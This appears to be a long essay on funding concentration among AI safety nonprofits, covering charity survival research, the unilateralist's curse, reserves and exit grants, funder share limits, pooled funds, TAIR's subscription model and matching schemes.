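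Lu, Shon and Zhang (2019), in *How Do Nonprofits Fail?*, studied survival alone. They followed 272,729 American charities between 2005 and 2015 and counted a charity as dissolved if it filed no tax return for three years in a row and permanently lost its tax exemption. By that test 9,663 dissolved, or 3.5%. They divided each charity's income into contributions, fees for services, investment income and everything else. If r₁ to r₄ are the four shares, the charity's score for variety is

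(1 − (r₁² + r₂² + r₃² + r₄²)) / (1 − ¼)

The score is 0 when all income is of one type and 1 when the four types are equal. A charity that scored 1 had about a 40% lower risk of dissolving in a given year than one that scored 0, after adjusting for size, age, location and other differences.

Few charities could raise their score from 0 to 1. More realistically, a charity that lives entirely on contributions might start earning half its income from fees, which would raise its score to 0.67 and corresponds to a 29% lower risk of dissolving. About 0.7% of the charities dissolved in an average year, so the difference is two closures a year for every thousand charities. Lu and colleagues warn that they found a correlation and can't show cause. A well-run charity may find it easier both to survive and to attract new kinds of income.

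A larger difficulty is that the score ignores who pays. It can be compared with the effective number of funders for four imaginary research nonprofits:

| Where the money comes from | Variety score | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|
| One foundation | 0 | 1 |
| Ten foundations, equal shares | 0 | 10 |
| Half from one foundation, half from one paying client | 0.67 | 2 |
| Half from one foundation, half from 500 people who pay to attend events | 0.67 | 4 |

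The first two nonprofits get the same score, although losing a single foundation would close one and reduce the other's income by a tenth. The study is therefore weak evidence that a nonprofit would be safer if it started charging for events. It can't show whether a nonprofit with one donor would be safer with ten, which is the question most alignment organisations have.

### How very large charities grew

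The strongest evidence for concentration comes from charities that became very large. Foster and Perreault (2007), in *How Nonprofits Get Really Big*, identified 144 American nonprofits, excluding hospitals and colleges, that had started in 1970 or later and reached at least $50 million in yearly revenue by 2003. Of the 110 with solid financial data, about 90% had one dominant type of income, such as government money or corporate gifts, which on average supplied just over 90% of their revenue.

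Most of these organisations still had many payers. Youth Villages, which works with troubled children, got more than 90% of its money from state governments, but from several departments in several states. Population Services International, a health charity, did depend on one payer when it was small, with the American government's aid agency supplying more than 90% of its roughly $4 million a year. By the time its yearly income had passed $200 million, the British, German and Dutch governments and the United Nations were also funding it.

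This makes the finding easier to reconcile with the others. A charity that specialises in government contracts learns how to win them and can use the same skill with the next government. It saves much of the cost of running several kinds of fundraising, and still survives if one funder leaves. It would look undiversified on the variety score, but its effective number of funders could be high.

Foster and Perreault also looked only at organisations that had succeeded. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 young charities concentrate on one type of income and another 1,000 spread their efforts. Of those that concentrate, 90 become very large and 400 close. Of the others, ten become very large and 100 close. A researcher who studies only the 100 very large charities will find that 90% of them concentrated, but will miss the 400 that concentrated and closed. Concentration could therefore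 be the best way to become very large and also the more dangerous strategy.

For a research nonprofit that lives on foundation grants, the study's most relevant finding may be that foundations were the main source of income for only two of the very large organisations. Foster and Perreault suggest that foundations usually prefer to start programmes and leave others to pay for them at full size. A small nonprofit with one foundation behind it is therefore in an ordinary position for its age. But if it means to grow much larger and stay that size, it has very few examples to follow, and relying on many funders would require several foundations that want the same thing.

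### Would two Coefficient Givings be better than one twice as large?

In 2026, an adviser to wealthy donors proposed that the new AI money should create a second organisation of Coefficient Giving's size instead of doubling the first. The adviser runs a small fund that might gain from this, and disclosed that. The field would have the same amount of money either way. Based on Manifund's forecasts for 2026, doubling Coefficient Giving would lower the effective number of funders from 3.0 to about 2.0, while creating a second funder of the same size would raise it to 3.8.

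The most serious objection to having several funders is that a donor who acts alone can do harm. If several funders each judge a risky project independently, the most optimistic of them decides whether it goes ahead. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. In AI safety, the project might be research that turns out to help people build more dangerous systems.

Adding funders makes both harmful and good projects more likely to be funded. Suppose each funder approves a harmful project 10% of the time and rejects a good one 40% of the time. With n independent funders, the probability that at least one approves a project is 1 − 0.9ⁿ if it is harmful and 1 − 0.4ⁿ if it is good.

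| Independent funders | Good project finds a backer | Harmful project finds a backer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 19% |
| 5 | 99% | 41% |
| 15 | Almost 100% | 79% |

Now suppose that 95 of every 100 proposals are good and five are harmful. Going from one funder to two gets about 23 more good projects funded and, on average, 0.45 more harmful ones. The second funder is worth adding unless a harmful project does more than about 50 times as much damage as a good one does good. Going from five funders to 15 gets about one more good project funded and two more harmful ones, which does more harm than good even if each harmful project does only modest damage. The error rates are guesses, but with many other rates, too, the first few additional funders bring most of the benefit and the harm keeps growing afterwards. Funders can also reduce the harm by sharing their assessments before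 they decide, though this makes their decisions less independent.

The curse matters much less for shared infrastructure. Paying to maintain a software library or keep a forum online will rarely cause a disaster, so the case for a second funder is stronger there than for risky research.

The other objections are practical. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, and a new organisation might hire them from Coefficient Giving. It would then have less expertise than Coefficient Giving for some years, and it would reject the same projects if its staff shared their former colleagues' opinions. Two funders may also pay for the same work by mistake, or spend time avoiding this. These problems are real, but they occur mostly in the first few years, and donors could avoid some of them by enlarging an existing funder such as Longview.

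Coefficient Giving's spending more than doubled in 2026, so the argument that it couldn't handle twice the money is less convincing. But it did this partly by having fewer people approve each grant, which makes a second opinion from outside more valuable.

In 2006, Warren Buffett pledged most of his fortune to the Gates Foundation instead of building a rival to it. That spared him the cost of hiring a second staff and gave the foundation's experienced staff far more to spend. He has since decided to leave the foundation out of his will, and in 2026 he left it out of his mid-year gifts for the first time. The foundation can carry on without him because it still has Bill Gates's money.

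## What protects infrastructure from a funder's change of course?

Finding a new funder can easily take a year, and until then a project has to run on the money it has. Reserves, advance notice and exit grants all give it more time to search. Other arrangements reduce how much a project loses when a funder leaves, or let someone else continue the work if the project closes.

### Reserves, notice and exit grants

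Suppose a project spends $3 million a year, with $1.8 million (60%) coming from one donor and $1.2 million from others. It has $1 million in reserve. If the main donor stops at once and nothing else changes, the reserve covers the shortfall for 1 / 1.8 = 0.56 years, or under seven months.

| What the donor and the project do | Months from the announcement until the money runs out |
|---|---|
| Donor stops at once | 6.7 |
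| Donor stops at once, project cuts costs by 30% the same day | 13.3 |
| Donor gives a year's notice | 18.7 |
| Year's notice, project cuts costs by 30% when the payments stop | 25.3 |
| Year's notice, project cuts costs by 30% on the day of the announcement | 37.3 |

A 30% cut lowers yearly costs to $2.1 million and halves the yearly shortfall, from $1.8 million to $0.9 million, so the same reserve lasts twice as long. If the project makes the cut on the day of the announcement, it also saves $0.9 million during the notice year, which nearly doubles the reserve and covers another full year's shortfall. But few managers will want to dismiss almost a third of their staff while the donor is still paying, especially if a new donor might appear in six months. The table's figures also exclude redundancy pay, and they hold only if the main donor lets the project keep what it doesn't spend.

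The Principles of Open Scholarly Infrastructure (POSI, 2015), a voluntary code for organisations that run research services, originally recommended a contingency fund of 12 months' operating costs, which would usually be enough to close in an orderly way. For the project above, that means $3 million, enough to last 20 months after the main donor stopped giving. If the project saved 5% of its budget every year, it would need more than 13 years to increase its reserve from $1 million to that amount.

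Eve (2023) complained that organisations checking themselves against the code were treating the 12 months as a strict rule, when it was only an example. The current version, POSI (2025), has no fixed number and asks each board to set a minimum and a maximum, and to consider what it would cost to close the service or hand it over. The maximum is sensible, because donors may wonder why an organisation with three years' savings needs their money.

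Saving has other drawbacks. Money held in reserve doesn't pay for current work such as fixing bugs, and many grants can't go into a reserve because the donor has tied them to particular work. But reserves still help when all the donors cut back together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person who replied thought the chance was probably above 10%. In such a crash, a reserve held in cash would keep its value.

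How much notice a project gets usually depends on how much time is left on its grant. A three-year grant gives three years' notice on its first day and none on its last. If the funder is equally likely to change its mind on any day, the project gets 18 months' notice on average. A rolling grant, which the funder extends by a year every year, always has between two and three years left, or 30 months on average. In return, the funder must pay for at least two more years of work it no longer wants. Either grant gives this protection only if the funder is legally bound to honor the full term or at least feels obliged to, and neither was true at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute.

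Reducing a grant gradually gives a project time to find other money, but each cut can also remove people who might have used that time to look for it. The Arabidopsis Information Resource, or TAIR, is a database about the genes of thale cress, a small weed that plant biologists study much as other biologists study mice. Almost all its money came from National Science Foundation grants. *Sustainable funding for biocuration* (Reiser, Berardini and colleagues, 2016) describes how TAIR's staff learned in 2009 that the agency would cut this funding by 25% a year and end it in 2013. By the end only four staff remained, and in September 2013 they founded a nonprofit to take over the database.

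In the runway calculation, an exit grant of $1.8 million would keep the example project going for 18.7 months, the same as a year's notice would. The grant is safer in one respect, because a funder can't easily take back money it has already paid, though a bankruptcy court might order its return. It is hard to persuade a foundation to spend generously, as MacArthur did, on work it has decided to stop funding.

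Sometimes a different funder provides interim support. Berger (2025) reported in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Open Philanthropy's science team had helped prevent the shutdown of VEuPath, a bioinformatics resource that researchers use to develop vaccines and drugs. Such a rescue depends on someone at a rich foundation noticing the problem in time.

### Limits on one funder's share

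A project can refuse to take more than a certain fraction of its budget from one donor, or the donor can refuse to give more. If the limit is c and everyone else gives E, the main funder's grant M must satisfy M ≤ c(M + E), which rearranges to

M ≤ E × c / (1 − c)

| Limit on the main funder's share | What it may add for each outside dollar | What the project can lose when an outside dollar leaves |
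|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0.67 | $1.67 |
| 50% | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 60% | $1.50 | $2.50 |
| 75% | $3.00 | $4.00 |

Limiting one funder's share of a grantee's budget can attract other donors. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want to limit Good Ventures' share, so each dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give about one more. This only works if Good Ventures wants to give more than the limit allows.

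A limit on the largest funder's share, meant to protect a project from that funder, can make the project much more vulnerable to losing its small ones. Suppose the example project has a 60% limit, and a donor who gives $300,000 a year leaves. Money from other funders falls from $1.2 million to $900,000, so the main funder's permitted grant falls from $1.8 million to $1.35 million. The project loses $750,000, a quarter of its budget, although the donor supplied only a tenth. Averaging the shares over three years would soften this, as would letting the main funder exceed the limit for a year after someone leaves.

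A project can also meet a limit on one funder's share of its budget by shrinking. In 2025 the other philanthropic funders of AI safety together gave about $157 million. If Coefficient Giving had limited itself to half of the field's total, it could have given only about $157 million instead of $409 million, and the field would have had about $252 million less. Funding would have been better balanced, but few grantees would have welcomed the cut.

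Matching is a gentler way to do the same thing. A donor who adds $1 for each outside dollar provides half of the matched money, and one who adds $2 provides two-thirds. The donor can still give more without a match, so nobody has to turn money away. The weakness is that the offer doesn't change the total if the main funder or the outside donors would have given the money anyway.

### Pooled funds and endowments

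A pooled fund spreads the loss of one donor across all the recipients. If five donors each pay for two projects and one leaves, two projects lose all their funding. If the five had pooled their money equally, all ten projects would face a 20% cut, which most could survive.

Berger's example is the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which raised $104 million to spend over four years on reducing lead poisoning. Its backers include the Gates Foundation, the ELMA Foundation and Good Ventures. Programme officers can make decisions quickly, and grantees can go to one fund instead of piecing together money from many. But the organisers must do more work at the start to agree on a strategy and recruit partners.

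A pool also gives applicants one decision-maker where they might have had several. The pooled fund for nuclear security that Carnegie announced in 2025 received nearly 500 applications to its first open call and chose 12, or about 2.4%, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Every partner turned down the rest at once, at least for that round. In alignment, UK AISI received more than 800 applications for its Alignment Project and announced 60 first grantees. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million, so the fund would still have about four-fifths of its money without OpenAI.

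Pooling doesn't make money permanent either. The first grants from the Open Source for Science Fund last only two years.

An endowment can fund infrastructure indefinitely if someone can afford to set it up. At a yearly payout of 5%, a $3 million annual budget needs $60 million of capital. Replacing only the main donor's $1.8 million a year needs $36 million, which would cover that donor's grants for 20 years even if it earned nothing. Donors have little reason to choose an endowment if they plan to spend all their money in their lifetime, or if they expect to lose interest or AI to transform the world within 20 years.

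Endowments have worked for research at universities, but universities have lasted for generations and teach many subjects. A software library may be obsolete in 15 years, and its endowment would then support something nobody uses. Endowing an independent grantmaker, as Moskovitz once considered, would avoid this because the grantmaker could move money between projects as needs changed.

### Charging the users: TAIR

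The code for research infrastructure also advises organisations to spend temporary funding only on temporary work and to pay for everyday operations from recurring income. TAIR is one of the few databases to have done this after losing its main funder.

TAIR's new nonprofit, Phoenix Bioinformatics, considered asking for voluntary contributions, but an earlier attempt to get corporate sponsorship had suggested that these always bring in less than compulsory fees, and they reward people who don't pay. Charging scientists to submit data wouldn't have worked, because TAIR's curators enter most of it after reading published papers. So Phoenix sold subscriptions from January 2014. It based each university's price on how much its researchers used the site, since some small universities with large plant biology departments used it far more than some big ones.

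Within a year, subscriptions were bringing in $860,000 annually, close to TAIR's starting budget in 1999. Of this, universities and other nonprofit institutions supplied 55%, governments 27%, companies 16% and individuals 2%. Among academic institutions, 98% renewed. Subscriptions also spread the cost beyond the United States. American taxpayers had previously paid for nearly everything, although only about a fifth of the users were American.

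To limit the loss of access, Phoenix made new data free after one year, let occasional visitors read a few recent pages a month, and gave free access to the poorest countries and to students on courses that use TAIR. Reiser and colleagues compared visits over about ten weeks in the autumn of 2013, before universities had to subscribe, with the same weeks in 2015. Visits fell by 2%, from 401,471 to 392,242, but page views rose. The number of scientists who submitted annotations also rose, from 97 to 123 a year.

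These are good results, but visit counts can't show how many people hit the monthly limit and gave up. Only about half of the users had a subscription. Visits had also been growing before they levelled off, so it may be fairer to compare the results with the growth that TAIR would otherwise have had.

Twelve years on, TAIR is still running. Reiser, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *Recent major changes to TAIR*, count 220 subscribing institutions, ten consortia and 517 individuals. Since 2025, registered individuals get 50 free units a year. Viewing a page about a gene uses one unit, and downloading a file of recent data uses 25. TAIR adds information from new papers more slowly than at the height of its government funding. It had no grant for its latest revision of the reference genome and relied on more than 100 volunteer scientists. They submitted the revision in April 2025, 15 months after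 the original target.

TAIR's income also depends partly on governments. *The Arabidopsis Information Resource in 2024* reports that a few national subscriptions supplied 25% of subscription revenue and universities another 61%. Many university libraries and laboratories depend on public money, so a deep cut to science budgets would affect TAIR through its customers.

The subscriptions are also hard to reconcile with the code, under which organisations should earn money from services and treat data as community property. TAIR charges for access to new data for the first year. But had it stayed free and lost its curators, it would soon have had no new data to share.

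Few projects could support themselves through subscriptions as TAIR did. It had tens of thousands of users and no close substitute, and Reiser and colleagues warn that smaller or newer databases might not earn enough. One solution is to share overheads. BioCyc, a collection of databases about bacteria, moved to subscriptions in 2016 and spreads the cost of its website over many species, according to *CyanoCyc cyanobacterial web portal*. Charging for a discussion forum or a free code library is harder, because its value depends on being open to everyone.

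### Letting someone else take over

If the organisation fails, its users may still be able to save the service. Eve (2023), in *What's the point of having open scholarly infrastructures*, argues that the underlying aim of the whole code is to let others copy the infrastructure and carry on. To do this, they need the software under an open licence, the data in a downloadable form, and a copy that the failing organisation doesn't control. The 2025 version of the code asks organisations to deposit their data and software with at least one trusted outside archive.

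TAIR keeps copies of its free data on Zenodo, a public research archive, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. A successor could start from those files immediately, but it would be a year behind and would have to find curators who know Arabidopsis.

While TAIR was losing its National Science Foundation grant, plant biologists designed a new portal called Araport, to which many groups could contribute data and tools. The foundation and a British agency funded Araport, which opened in 2014. It added useful kinds of data, but it still took its curated gene summaries mainly from TAIR, whose curators the foundation had stopped funding.

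Organisations can also write a living will, a public plan for closing or handing over the service. POSI's *Principles of Open Scholarly Infrastructure Comparison between version 1.1 and 2.0* (2025) says that version 2.0 covers any transfer to another organisation, planned or not, and asks for criteria that a successor must meet. Writing the plan takes few resources, but somebody has to keep it current. CLOCKSS's *Foundations of Trust* reports that CLOCKSS, an archive of scholarly literature, had not updated its plan for five years, though its board was reviewing it.

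Anyone can archive a forum's public posts, but its private data is harder to transfer because members may not want a stranger to inherit their private messages and email addresses. Under the 2025 code, organisations should decide in advance how they would handle such data in a transfer.

### New donors or the same money?

Alignment funders have mostly tried matching, advice to other donors, and shared grantmaking schemes. The best documented match began in August 2023 and involved two funds run by EA Funds. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants to individuals and new projects, many of them in AI safety, and the EA Infrastructure Fund supports the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy had been supplying a substantial part of both budgets and all of the operating costs. The heads of both funds also worked at Open Philanthropy.

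Both sides wanted the funds to be visibly independent, so the two heads agreed to step down. Instead of a fixed grant, Open Philanthropy offered $2 for every $1 from other donors for six months, up to $3.5 million for each fund. It excluded donations from anyone who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year, or the wider field more than $20 million, because matching those would have tied the funds more closely to existing large donors. Open Philanthropy still supplied two-thirds of the money raised through the match.

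The Long-Term Future Fund had used its whole match by 21 December. Other donors must therefore have given at least $1.75 million in about four months, or $440,000 a month, compared with EA Funds' forecast of $120,000. The Infrastructure Fund had drawn only $1.3 million of its match by then, which implies $650,000 from other donors. Some of these people would have given in December anyway, and many were probably already donors to the movement. But the match was meant to bring in money from sources other than Good Ventures, and these donations did come from other sources.

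Open Philanthropy's own contribution, however, probably did not add to the field's total funding. Claire Zabel, who ran the programme that paid for the match, wrote that the money would otherwise probably have gone to other grantmaking projects in the same portfolio.

The matching also didn't restore the Long-Term Future Fund to its former size. The fund made about $10 million in grants in 2022, but by July 2026 a rough estimate put its giving at $3 million a year. It had not published an account of its payouts for a long time and was in a transition that could delay grants. Six months of matching may be too short to build a lasting group of donors.

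The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants had the same main donor, Jaan Tallinn. The fund's late 2023 round came to $21.29 million, but it notes that this included $9.62 million, or 45%, that Lightspeed had recommended and that Tallinn had asked to have added to the total. Applicants gained a second set of evaluators, which was useful, but hardly a second source of money.

The fund has also made matching pledges, which its software treated specially when it compared applications. In a comment on the announcement of Lightcone Commons, a past recipient of such a pledge wrote that "lots of the matching isn't really counterfactual". The same person pointed out that a grant Coefficient Giving makes with Moskovitz's money could count as the match for a grant he makes through Lightcone Commons, and that Tallinn could match himself in the same way. Lightcone Commons gives matching pledges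 no special treatment and leaves evaluators to judge whether a pledge makes a grant more effective.

One proposal is to split each project's cost among the donors who want it, so that none of them holds back in the hope that others will pay. Each donor ranks projects or evaluators, and donors who want the same project share its cost in proportion to their total budgets. If Tallinn brings $10 million, Moskovitz brings $5 million and both want a project to receive $150,000, Tallinn pays $100,000 and Moskovitz $50,000. If Moskovitz withdraws before the round closes, the software moves his $50,000 share to Tallinn, which leaves less money for the projects at the bottom of Tallinn's list. This protects a popular project well within a round, but gives no protection to a project that only one donor wanted.

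Lightcone Commons also offers a kind of bridge loan. A donor can give a trusted person a budget for immediate grants. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it at least as much, the first $10,000 of the award goes back into the budget. The project doesn't have to wait for the round, and the grantor bears the risk that the project wins nothing.

The donors who tentatively signed up for the first round were mostly familiar:

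| Source | Tentative amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn and Moskovitz | $15 million | 62% |
| Long-Term Future Fund and ARM Fund | $4 million | 16% |
| Two anonymous donors | $5 million or more | 21% |
| Two named individuals | $0.3 million | 1% |

At most about a fifth of this money was new to the field, and only if both anonymous donors were new. The forecast for the round had more than doubled by November, so the final share may be higher. Ought, a research nonprofit, now sponsors a themed fund through the platform (Lightcone Commons, *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*). In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) hopes the platform will attract people who have become rich at AI companies, most of whom are too busy to assess grants themselves. Mowshowitz is one of its paid evaluators, who receive 2% of the money they direct, but has also seen the older process at the Survival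 and Flourishing Fund from inside. In 2026 that fund gave its evaluators about 30 hours each to deal with more than 200 applications, and Mowshowitz thought the process was breaking down.

Coefficient Giving's advice to other donors is the effort most likely to have brought in new money. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of what it raised or directed in 2024, according to Berger, and about a fifth of a larger total in 2025. Those figures cover every cause, and the lead fund accounts for some of the growth. For AI, Coefficient Giving says it can usually offer outside donors grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures would fund, partly because of the share limits. It has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning holds for policy groups in particular. A conservative think tank gains more from a conservative donor than from another grant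 from Good Ventures, which is one reason Coefficient Giving often advises such donors separately instead of pooling their money.

Advice leaves much of the judgement with the same staff. Lightcone Commons adds judges, but its money has so far come largely from the same fortunes. Neither gives grantees much notice. Donors can leave Lightcone Commons at any time before a round closes. Once they have locked in their grants, they have two months to pay, and the only penalty for not paying is that they can't take part again.
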